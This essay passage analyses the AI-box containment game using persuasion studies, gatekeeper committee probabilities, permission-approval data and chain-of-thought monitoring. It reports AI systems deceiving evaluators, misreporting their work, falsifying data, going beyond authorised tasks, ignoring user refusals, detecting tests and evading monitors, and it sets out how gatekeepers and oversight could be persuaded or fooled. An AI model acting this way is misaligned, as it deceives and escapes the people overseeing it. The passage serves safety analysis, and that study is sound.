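A gatekeeper has to make a decision, so experiments on decisions are closer to his situation than experiments on opinions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people discussed imaginary dilemmas about money or relationships with an AI assistant. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. The assistant was either neutral or had a hidden aim of steering participants towards a harmful option.

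In the dilemmas about relationships, people who talked to a manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases, compared with 12.8 percent for those who talked to a neutral one. For financial choices, the manipulative assistant's rate was about 60 percent. The paper gives the neutral assistant's rate as 35.8 percent in its summary and 28.3 percent in its results, both well below the manipulative assistant's rate. Giving the manipulative assistant a set of established psychological tactics did not make people switch more often. Over three quarters of people who talked to a manipulative assistant considered it helpful.

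These results show how easily an adviser with a hidden motive can mislead someone who wants advice. The participants had no reason to suspect the assistant and lost nothing by choosing badly, whereas a gatekeeper knows that the AI may be hostile and has decided in advance what to do.

People can learn to distrust an AI if they see its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. A model that always argued for a wrong answer persuaded participants 48 percent of the time when they never learned the right answers, but 21 percent of the time when they learned the right answer after each conversation. In a separate experiment, people followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time.

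Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, which complicates the finding that facts persuade best. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted most. A laboratory could therefore improve its chances of keeping an AI contained by choosing its gatekeeper carefully and letting that person find out when the AI has misled them. But even with feedback, about one person in five followed a model that had been wrong every time.

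### From a shifted opinion to a broken rule

Whether an average shift of 13 points could make committed people break a rule depends on how close they already are to giving in. Suppose, for illustration, that we could measure gatekeepers' willingness to release an AI from 0 to 100, and that they release it once their willingness passes 50. Their willingness follows a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. About one gatekeeper in 740 would start above 50. If a conversation raised everyone's willingness by 13 points, about one in 22 would be above 50. That is more than 30 times as many, though over 95 percent of gatekeepers would still refuse.

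The experiments therefore support the claim that an AI could persuade some gatekeeper much better than the claim that it could persuade any gatekeeper. The calculation also understates the difficulty of the AI's task, because it treats what people say they think as a guide to what they will do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI's effects on attitudes could be unrelated to its effects on behaviour. Unlike a gatekeeper who releases the AI, a participant who moves from 30 to 60 on a question about housing policy has broken no promise and will not have to explain himself to anyone.

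*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether an AI can persuade people to break a rule. Vishing is telephone fraud that tricks people into giving away confidential information. The researchers asked 240 people to play a secretary at a fictional company and answer three calls from an AI voice system based on GPT-4. In one of the calls, the system tried to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number. Participants did not know in advance that the callers were AIs.

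The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last. The first group heard only that they should behave professionally, and 77 percent of them gave the information away. In the second group, which also heard that secretaries should not disclose confidential information to unknown callers, 58 percent gave it away. The third group received examples of what to protect, and the rate fell to 38 percent. The fourth group learned that criminals had already attacked the company by telephone and that its employees were responsible for protecting its information, but 33 percent still gave the information away. With only 60 people in that group, the true rate could be between about 23 and 46 percent.

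A clear warning more than halved the AI's success but left a third of the people vulnerable to a system much weaker than today's. That is a serious problem for anyone who plans to rely on an ordinary employee and a training video, but it is weaker evidence about a gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse. The caller posed as somebody with a right to the information, such as a colleague from the IT department, so a secretary could disclose it while believing that he was following the rule. The gatekeeper in the 2002 claim knows who is asking and why, so the AI would have to persuade him to break the rule knowingly. The secretaries also had a competing duty to be helpful, and the secrets were invented, so disclosing them hurt nobody.

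The people who protected the information rarely did so by winning an argument. About a quarter of all participants refused, some citing company policy and some giving no reason. Another 48 put the caller off, for example by suggesting an email or a colleague who could help. In the AI-box game, the gatekeeper can't put the AI off like this, but he can still refuse.

A more direct test would promise each volunteer £100 for not pressing a button during a two-hour text conversation with a leading model. The volunteers would know that the model would try to make them press it and could not pay them. Other volunteers would talk to a skilled human under the same conditions, which would show whether the AI had any advantage at this task. If none of 300 people pressed the button, the model's success rate would very probably be below 1 percent. If 299 pressed it, the model would be extremely persuasive,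 but the remaining volunteer would still disprove the claim that it could persuade anyone in two hours.

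## Is there one person who decides whether to let the AI out?

Persuasion experiments measure average effects across thousands of people, but in the 2002 setting the AI has to persuade only one. The gatekeeper decides alone, and no colleague can delay or reverse his decision. The AI can therefore focus entirely on one person's beliefs and weaknesses, and a brief lapse in his judgment is enough for it to get out.

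Giving one person sole authority also helps contain the AI, because if that gatekeeper refuses, the AI cannot try someone else, such as a tired technician or the night janitor whom Yudkowsky's rules exclude. Adding people can therefore make release less likely if they must all agree, or more likely if each can act alone.

### Three gatekeepers instead of one

Suppose that each person gives in with probability 0.2, and that their decisions are independent. A single gatekeeper then releases the AI in 20 percent of cases. If three people must all agree, the probability is

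0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 percent. If each of the three can release the AI alone, it stays in the box only when all of them hold out, so the probability of release is

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488

or 48.8 percent. The same three people are 61 times as likely to release the AI under the second rule. Larger groups widen the gap:

| Number of people | All must agree | A majority must agree | Anyone can release |
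|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.8% | 67.2% |

A committee helps much less against an AI that persuades almost everybody. If each member gives in with probability 0.95, a three-person committee that must agree unanimously still releases the AI 86 percent of the time. A majority vote is then worse than a single gatekeeper, because at least two of the three give in more than 99 percent of the time. If a superintelligence could persuade anyone, given enough time with each person, no committee of any size would stop it. Committees are therefore a good answer only to the weaker claim that some gatekeeper would yield.

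Requiring everyone to agree can also keep a safe AI in the box. If five careful people each independently had a 90 percent chance of approving a safe AI, all five would approve it only 59 percent of the time. A laboratory that wanted to use its AI would be tempted to settle for a majority.

### One argument for the whole committee

The 0.8 percent figure assumes that the three people decide independently, which is unlikely if a single AI talks to all of them. An argument that persuades one engineer is more likely than average to persuade a colleague with the same training, employer and worries.

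Suppose that in one case out of five the AI finds an argument that persuades each member with probability 0.8, while in the other cases each gives in with probability only 0.05. Each member still gives in 20 percent of the time overall, but all three now give in together in about 10 percent of cases, nearly 13 times as often as before. If any one member can release the AI alone, the same change lowers the risk from 49 percent to 31 percent, because the members' failures overlap more. In the extreme case, where whatever persuades one member persuades them all, every rule in the table gives a 20 percent risk, the same as with one person deciding.

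The members also affect one another. The first to change his mind can argue the AI's case to the others with a credibility that the AI lacks. A sceptic can warn them against it, as the bystander did in the British test before the maintainer refused the agent's code. A laboratory could make a shared weakness less likely by choosing people with different backgrounds and different reasons for refusing, and keeping them apart until they vote. But the separation would also prevent a sceptic from warning the others.

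### Proposals for several gatekeepers

Yudkowsky listed several variants of the game at the end of his 2002 page. In the simplest, a committee of real players decides, either unanimously or by majority. In another, the gatekeeper can physically free the AI but has no social right to. In the most realistic variant, every member of a committee can physically free the AI, but they have the right to do so only when they act together. The AI can talk secretly with any member, who can then report the conversation to the others truthfully or falsely.

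On paper, that committee can release the AI only if every member agrees, which gives the 0.8 percent risk, but its hardware lets any one member do it, which gives the 48.8 percent risk. The real risk is probably between the two, because betraying one's colleagues is harder than voting with them. Engineers could lower it with a lock that opens only when every member turns a key. The reported games with identifiable players all had a single gatekeeper. Yudkowsky recommended setting aside much more time for games with several gatekeepers and said he did not have that time himself.

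People who discussed the games online later proposed a more elaborate arrangement. One gatekeeper talks to the AI, and a second, who only reads the transcripts, must also agree before the AI gets out. The second gatekeeper has no other contact with the AI or the first gatekeeper, and they may not know he exists. The laboratory schedules breaks and imposes a delay before any decision takes effect. Additional readers each follow one line of argument and can block release until they are satisfied that the first gatekeeper has considered it properly. Other people watch the first gatekeeper for signs of irrationality and can have him replaced.

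A hidden reader would have undermined much of Tuxedage's method, which relied on speed and on knowing his opponent. An AI cannot tailor its words to someone it has never heard of. But the hidden reader sees the same text as the first gatekeeper, so an argument that works on people in general would work on him too. A superintelligence might also guess that hidden readers exist and write for them.

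As a further safeguard, the proposal had separate copies of the AI, with no shared memory, talk to different gatekeepers while readers checked the conversations for contradictions. One objection was that identical copies could predict what the others would say. But each copy would have to do this without knowing how the other conversations had gone, which is harder than staying consistent in one conversation. Another critic feared that people who relied on such precautions would put less effort into making the AI itself safe. Others replied that taking precautions doesn't have to make people careless, since careful drivers also wear seat belts.

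Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, removes humans from the decision altogether. He argues that they might not be able to follow a proof that a superintelligence is aligned, and that a superintelligence might trick them into accepting an invalid one. In his protocol, other boxed AIs judge the proof instead:

1. Engineers put several very different superintelligences into separate boxes. The AIs cannot talk to humans or directly to one another, and can only file documents in a shared system that keeps a record.
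2. An AI that considers itself aligned files a proof. External monitors attach a description of its current hardware and software, which it cannot edit.
3. The other AIs judge the proof without seeing one another's judgements.
4. The largest group of AIs whose judgements have tended to agree over time decides by majority whether the proof is valid. AIs gain reputation for judgements that this group considers correct and lose it for the rest.
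5. An AI gets out if several AIs of high reputation have verified its proof and its own reputation is high.

If the group finds hidden messages in an AI's documents, the operators terminate that AI. Negozio compares the method to how a professor might question students who claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Students who are telling the truth will agree, while liars who have not prepared an answer probably won't.

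The mathematics follows the same idea. If two honest AIs make mistakes independently with probabilities *e*₁ and *e*₂, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

(1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₁*e*₂

With error rates of 10 percent, this is 0.82. Negozio assumes that any pair containing a dishonest AI agrees only half the time, independently on each question. With enough questions, the honest AIs then stand out. For *n* AIs and *m* questions, the probability that every pair's measured agreement lies within *g* of its expected value is at least

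1 − *n*(*n* − 1)e^(−2*mg*²)

For ten AIs, 200 questions and *g* = 0.15, that is about 98.9 percent. A margin of 0.15 is small enough to separate expected agreement of 0.82 from 0.5, so the method would very probably identify the honest AIs, provided there are at least two.

Nearly everything depends on the assumption about dishonest AIs. Two dishonest AIs would always agree, even without communicating, if both approved every request likely to loosen the boxes. A more patient one could judge honestly until it reached the proof it wanted approved. It would agree with the honest AIs almost every time and so join the group that decides. The engineers who add more judges to the human committee face the same difficulty, since different judges can share a motive or a mistake.

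Negozio leaves open how to make the AIs sufficiently different and how to build boxes that do not leak. He also acknowledges that keeping many superintelligences makes it more likely that at least one will escape.

### The company's decision

The closest thing today to opening the box is a company's decision to offer a model to customers, which it makes before the public talks to the model. Companies call this a release, although the model usually stays on computers they control and customers use it within limits set by the company. OpenAI's listed safeguards for GPT-6 Astra include an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model.

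The decision is also rarely a plain yes or no. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by some weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, then limited its release because of the model's hacking ability. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

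Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision applied only to GPT-6.1. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Persuading one tester would do little to get a model released to the public. The model would have to perform well across a company's evaluations, which takes a different skill from wearing down a person who has resolved to refuse. Those evaluations resemble Person1's original plan of waiting until he was convinced. GPT-6.1 Astra did not convince OpenAI's evaluators, but a model that behaved well only because it recognised the tests might have passed.

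Several people inside a company can stop a release, but each company decides for itself. One developer's caution therefore doesn't restrain its competitors, though a government can. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* mentions that in 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to pull its latest models, Fable and Mythos, over concerns that people could coax them into revealing security flaws in software. A government can give such an order because the models run on the company's own computers.

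### The engineer who believed the chatbot

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, concluded after long text conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA (language model for dialogue applications) that it was sentient. He compared it to a "kid that happened to know physics" (Prater, 2022, *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*). Google placed him on leave after he published transcripts of the conversations.

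Lemoine then said that LaMDA had asked him to find it an attorney. In *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), he said that he only introduced the two and that the chatbot hired the lawyer itself. Google dismissed him on 22 July 2022, and *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (Kantrowitz, 2022) reported it the same day. The company disputed his claims about LaMDA but said it dismissed him for violating its employment and data security policies, according to *Google fires software engineer who claimed LaMDA AI chatbot is sentient* (Washington Examiner).

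This is evidence that text alone can move a professional to act against his employer's wishes and lose his job for it, and LaMDA was far less capable than the models of 2026. The case is weaker evidence for the 2002 claim, because nothing in these reports suggests that LaMDA was planning to get out, and Lemoine had not resolved beforehand to resist it. He is also the one employee who made the news, so we can't tell from his case how often such conversations have this effect.

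Lemoine believed LaMDA was sentient, but he had no authority to release it and could not persuade the people who did. He published transcripts and involved a lawyer, but the model stayed where it was. A gatekeeper with the same belief and sole authority could have released it. Even without that authority, an insider can leak information and involve other people, which would matter more if a capable AI had chosen the information.

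### When nobody can take the model back

An employee who could copy a model's weights would resemble the gatekeeper of 2002 much more closely. The weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. Some companies deliberately publish the weights, and can then no longer switch the model off, remove its access to tools or insist on safety filters.

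In the summer of 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed a model whose weights it had planned to publish, to allow more safety tests. In The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*, OpenAI's chief executive explains that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back". Publishing weights is the decision companies make today that is most like release in the AI-box game, because it happens once and nobody can undo it. But the model doesn't have to ask for it, because companies publish weights for their own reasons, such as attracting developers who will build on the model.

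After a model is published, everyone who downloads it decides separately what to connect it to, so any one of them can release it even if all the others refuse. If 100,000 people download the weights and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the model unrestricted access to the internet and their bank account, ten people would do so on average, and the chance that nobody does is about 0.005 percent. How much this matters depends on what the model could do with the access.

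### Users who approve one action at a time

People who use agents make much smaller decisions, many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove users were careless.

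Anthropic's 2026 article describes an experiment that gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

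Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they would not have lost their own files through a mistake. But studies by researchers with no product to promote have found broadly similar results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

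One group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the agent was already working. In this group, 148 of a possible 245 overreaching actions went ahead, and the users had approved 133 of those 148. People who reviewed each action individually did better, but they still let through roughly 40 percent of the overreaching ones.

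Some users approve an AI agent's requests without checking them or cannot tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of those 105 and uninformative requests in 31, with some overlap. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than from growing trust.

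Refusing a request does not always stop the agent either. One of those practitioners turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. She had a gatekeeper's authority but no technical barrier to enforce it. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

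None of these agents had to win an argument. Their users wanted the work done, expected most requests to be harmless and had no instruction to treat the agent as an adversary. The 2002 gatekeeper, by contrast, has one question to answer and knows it is momentous. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that people take more care over larger questions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often. The low refusal rate for single commands is therefore a poor guide to how a resolute gatekeeper would behave, but a much better guide to how an agent could gain wide access through many small permissions, none of which looks like a decision to release it.

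Software now does part of this gatekeeping and can also be persuaded, so Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the model that checks the agent's actions. If that model blocks Claude Code three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

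## Is the conversation private, and is the AI's word all there is?

The rules of the 2002 AI-box game leave the gatekeeper alone with the AI and unable to check what it tells him. A laboratory could have one of these conditions without the other. A team might read every message and still be unable to tell whether a drug the AI designed is safe. Or a gatekeeper might talk with the AI in private while colleagues test the drug.

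Privacy helps the AI because nobody else is there to notice that the gatekeeper's judgement is slipping, or to point out a trick he has missed. It also lets the AI use appeals that the gatekeeper might act on but be too embarrassed to repeat to a colleague, such as flattery or a promise to cure his daughter.

The lack of checks helps the AI only if the gatekeeper treats its word as evidence. If he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is safe, hearing it say so should leave him at 10 percent, because a safe AI and a dangerous one that wanted to get out would both say it. Many people are less careful. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, for example, some participants followed the adviser that was always wrong.

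A good test would give the gatekeeper real evidence. If 95 percent of safe AIs would pass it but only 20 percent of dangerous ones, the chance that an AI is safe after passing is

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.35

Checks can therefore also help a dangerous AI get out, because passing one helps its case more than anything it could say about itself.

### Who can read a chat

Companies that run chatbots keep records by default. The table gives the main rules for personal accounts in 2026, taken from OpenAI, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. All three may keep some chats longer for legal or security reasons.

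| Chatbot | Who may read a chat | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Authorised staff and contractors, to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve models (users can opt out of the last) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Claude | Safety staff enforcing the usage policy, or other staff if the user shares the chat as feedback | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 2 years if software flags a violation; up to 5 years, without the user's identity, if the user allows training |
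| Gemini | Human reviewers, including contractors, who read a subset of chats | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; up to 3 years if a reviewer has read it |

Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, the company may also monitor anything people submit to its services in order to prevent fraud, crime and misuse, and the administrators of a business account can read its members' chats. OpenAI gives users' data to a government if the government follows a valid legal process or if the company believes somebody is in danger of death or serious injury.

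Business customers can get more privacy. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* describes agreements under which the company keeps nothing. In June 2026 Anthropic made an exception for Mythos-class models, its most capable, and began keeping all business conversations with them for 30 days to support its safety work. Customers objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI had announced a system the month before that monitors conversations for safety without storing them. Software can therefore screen a conversation even when no one can read it afterwards.

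People who download a model's weights and run it on their own computers have the most privacy. Their messages never reach the developer, so nobody there can read the conversation, screen it or step in.

Storing a chat is still much less protective than having a colleague in the room. Suppose reviewers read one chat in a thousand, chosen at random, and recognise manipulation whenever they see it. If a model manipulates 5,000 users in one chat each, the chance that reviewers see at least one of those chats is over 99 percent. If it manipulates a single user, the chance is 0.1 percent. Reviewers may also read the chat too late to prevent harm. AISI's staff had records of every run but noticed the July 2026 attacks only on the fourth day. Records therefore protect much better against a model that manipulates the public than against one that has to persuade one gatekeeper once.

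Screening software works faster, but much of it looks for danger from the user. Anthropic's software flags chats that break its usage policy. OpenAI has a model write short notes on signs that a user may harm himself or others, so that ChatGPT can respond more carefully in later chats. A gatekeeper would need software that monitors the AI. OpenAI introduced something similar for customers with GPT-6 Astra, which monitors the model itself for misbehaviour, but it covers uses in which the model has tools, and the AI of 2002 had only text.

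Someone who chats with a commercial model therefore has little guaranteed privacy but is mostly alone with the model. Being alone matters more for persuasion, because a reviewer who may read the chat later cannot interrupt it while it is happening.

### Testing whether a model tells the truth

Developers can check a model without relying on its word by giving it tasks whose correct outcome they already know, reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and studying the activity inside its network.

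OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, compares models' accounts of their work with what they actually did. On programming tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. Apollo Research tested both models on a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. When the testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim or withheld a correction. An overseer who had only Astra's answers would have believed the data were sound.

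Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained how inaccurate data would cause harm. But Apollo did not take Astra's low rates as substantial evidence that it is well aligned. The testing had lasted only three days, and at the model's highest reasoning setting, 50.6 percent of its samples contained a remark that it was being evaluated. Suppose the dangerous AIs in the earlier example recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do. They then pass 60 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, and a pass raises the gatekeeper's estimate from 10 percent to only 15 percent.

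Hiding a test from an AI is difficult. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and asked it to find out where it was and why. It identified AISI, worked out an employee's full name, and concluded that it was in an evaluation. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information. They add that removing every clue may not help, because an empty environment also suggests a test.

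### Reading a model's reasoning

Models such as Astra reason in writing before they act or answer, and developers use other models to read this chain of thought and report anything suspicious. It can reveal things that a model's behaviour leaves unclear. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra often asked the user for permission before certain actions (81 percent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent). In some cases its chain of thought showed that it had recognised the messages as automated, though its actions alone might have suggested that it mistook them for consent.

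Monitoring a model's chain of thought is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. Most of the difference comes from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often leave out what a monitor needs. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning.

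Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box game assume an AI that can fake its visible thoughts. OpenAI measures a mild form of this ability by telling models how to write their chains of thought, for example only in lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. OpenAI has not established why the ability grew so quickly.

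Astra is still some way from the AI that the rules describe. It escaped the monitors mostly when testers had instructed it to, though OpenAI also saw some cases in which it tried merely because it knew about a monitor. Astra did not seem able to hide the reasoning a task required inside innocent text. When a specialised monitor had access to its actions as well as its chain of thought, the monitor detected almost all of Astra's prompted sabotage.

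OpenAI released the model anyway, because its tests showed that Astra respects restrictions better than its predecessor, Sol. In one of those tests, OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks with both models and judged misbehaviour from their chains of thought, the method that has weakened. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. If the monitors were less than about 47 percent as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, Astra would have misbehaved more. Tests that count actions directly avoid this problem, and they also favour Astra. In one, Sol tried to get around a warning or an access restriction in 64 percent of runs, compared with 19 percent for Astra.

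Outside experts were more worried about the models that will follow. They told Fortune (2026) that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that lets a model repeat internal processing steps without writing anything down. Other companies, they said, might take the design so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. But in mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo pointed out.

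Studying a model's internal activity could get around this difficulty, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. So far, Anthropic has found only weak evidence this way that Mythos 5's statements sometimes differ from what goes on inside it. OpenAI says it is investigating monitoring of internal activity, among other alternatives. Neither company has yet described it as a replacement for reading the chain of thought.

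All these methods show how a model tends to behave, but a gatekeeper can't use them to check whether a particular statement is true, such as a claim that a disaster will follow unless he opens the box tonight. He needs evidence from outside the conversation for that, like the evidence Sinan Can Demir got by running the British agent's code himself.

### From two hours to several months

An AI that knows its gatekeeper well can choose its arguments better. Tuxedage advises people never to play the AI-box game with friends, partly because a friend playing the AI can tailor his arguments and the gatekeeper will feel more sympathy for him. Strangers who play for two hours have little time to get to know each other, and the game cannot reproduce a long acquaintance because the players skip any longer stretch of time.

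A chat that starts afresh gives the AI even less to work with. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a mode in which the model does not use saved memories, personal instructions or connected services, so it begins with almost no knowledge of the user. OpenAI may still carry over limited safety information from earlier chats. The user, who remembers earlier chats, can close one that becomes uncomfortable, put the same question to a fresh copy and compare the answers.

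With memory switched on, an assistant can draw on months of earlier conversations. Google's assistant can also use information from other services, such as search history. Someone who talks to an assistant for 20 minutes a day spends about 60 hours with it in six months, which is thirty times the minimum length of an AI-box game. By then its memory may include what the user fears, whom they trust and which arguments have changed their mind before. Tuxedage had to research such things about SoundLogic in advance.

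It is uncertain how much this would help. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, but none of the participants had been talking to the AI for months. An assistant that remembers its user could also keep renewing its influence, which would otherwise fade.

A developer's safeguards can also become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2025 about its protections for people in distress, as THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported. Some dangers become apparent only across several conversations, so the company started writing notes that carry over between chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that these changes improved the rate of safe responses by 39 percent in tests about suicide and self-harm that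 ran across several chats, and by 52 percent in tests about harming others. Memory can therefore help the people who oversee an AI as well as the AI itself. But these notes concern dangers to and from the user, and an AI slowly winning the user's trust might say nothing that the software is designed to detect.

The game most resembles the two-hour session, but it was meant to represent a situation more like that of the assistant that remembers. Person1 planned to keep his AI in the box until he was convinced it was safe, which could take months of daily conversation with the same few people. Vinge's prisoner likewise gets free by influencing his masters over a long period. Today's assistants differ from both because they have shown no aim that lasts from one chat to the next, and their users can delete what they remember.

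A laboratory could use the same option as a safeguard. If it erased the AI's memory every evening, the gatekeeper would remember every argument the AI had tried, while the AI would start each morning with no memory of him. This would make the AI less useful, because it could not build on the previous day's work unless somebody gave it notes, and the notes might contain messages from the AI to itself.

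## Which assumptions were given up, and did anyone say so?

Erasing a boxed AI's memory from time to time is an old proposal. The Alignment Forum entry on boxing lists it among the strategies in two papers from the early 2010s, *Thinking inside the box* and Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity*. The list also includes keeping the AI away from all machinery, limiting what it can tell people and learn from them, encrypting parts of its program, and running it in a virtual world where any hostile intentions would show first. So within about ten years of the 2002 dialogue, researchers were openly proposing changes to its setup.

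By 2026 the setting had changed much further. Agents have tools, companies decide on releases, and software screens many of the conversations. A critic could say that people in the field used Yudkowsky's games to argue that boxes were hopeless, then moved on to systems without boxes and never said which parts of the old argument had stopped applying. One way to test this charge is to compare texts of known date, looking for where an assumption disappears and whether anyone remarks on it.

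### What the later papers kept

Yudkowsky's page about the test is a poor guide to whether he changed his mind. The statement that the test "has actually been run on two occasions" is still there, although he had played three more games by 2008. He evidently stopped updating this part of the page, so we can't assume he still agrees with all of it.

The containment papers of 2016 and 2017 openly changed the setting. Babcock and his co-authors restricted conversation with the AI, and Armstrong and O'Rourke removed its reason to seek release. Both teams did so because they took the danger of persuasion seriously.

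In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) treats the box as one of several safety methods, alongside shut-off mechanisms and tripwires, and reports general agreement that such methods are "at best temporary safety measures". He also openly states and defends two of the old assumptions. He studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case should also handle the simpler ones. He also considers only one AI, which he calls "a simplifying assumption". He thinks several AIs are harder to make safe than one, so if nobody can make even one safe, there is no need to analyse several.

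His argument for studying the hardest case only justifies extending successes to weaker systems. A box that could hold a self-improving superintelligence would presumably hold GPT-6 Astra. But if every box failed against a superintelligence, we still wouldn't know whether a good one could hold Astra. So anyone who applies the pessimism of these papers to present models needs a further argument.

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) divides AI safety into three layers. The first covers systems that work as intended and resist attack, the second covers fairness, transparency and accountability, and the third covers alignment with human values, disinformation and misuse. The definitions of these layers mention neither a box nor a gatekeeper. Most of the publications the review cites are from the four years before its cut-off, which a revision has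 moved to 2025, so a dialogue from 2002 could be left out without anyone having refuted it.

This is the closest any of these texts comes to the silence the critic complains about. But Chen and colleagues were surveying research on language models. They would have had something to retract only if they had previously relied on the 2002 setting, and nothing suggests that they had.

### An argument that vanished for five months

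The Alignment Forum entry shows that a deletion can be misleading. On 16 April 2020 an editor called Ruby removed 2,984 characters and added 222. The removed text included the statement that a superintelligence could persuade somebody, most likely its "human liaison", to free it, and a list of ways it might do this, such as offering its liberator enormous wealth. The short replacement only raised the question of whether people could prevent the AI from convincing them to let it out.

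In August another editor, Multicore, added a description of the AI-box game. On 12 September Ruby put back 2,996 characters and removed 223, which restored the old passage almost exactly. For the five months before that, the page had contained a question in place of the claim.

Neither of Ruby's two large edits has a note explaining it, and the only note among the ten most recent edits is about the formatting of a list of links. The persuasion argument was removed between the March and June 2020 versions, but its later restoration suggests ordinary housekeeping rather than that the forum had abandoned it. The history shows no edit after September 2020, so the argument's presence in the entry is weak evidence that anyone reaffirmed it once chatbots and agents had arrived, since perhaps nobody updated the entry.

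### The box becomes "quaint"

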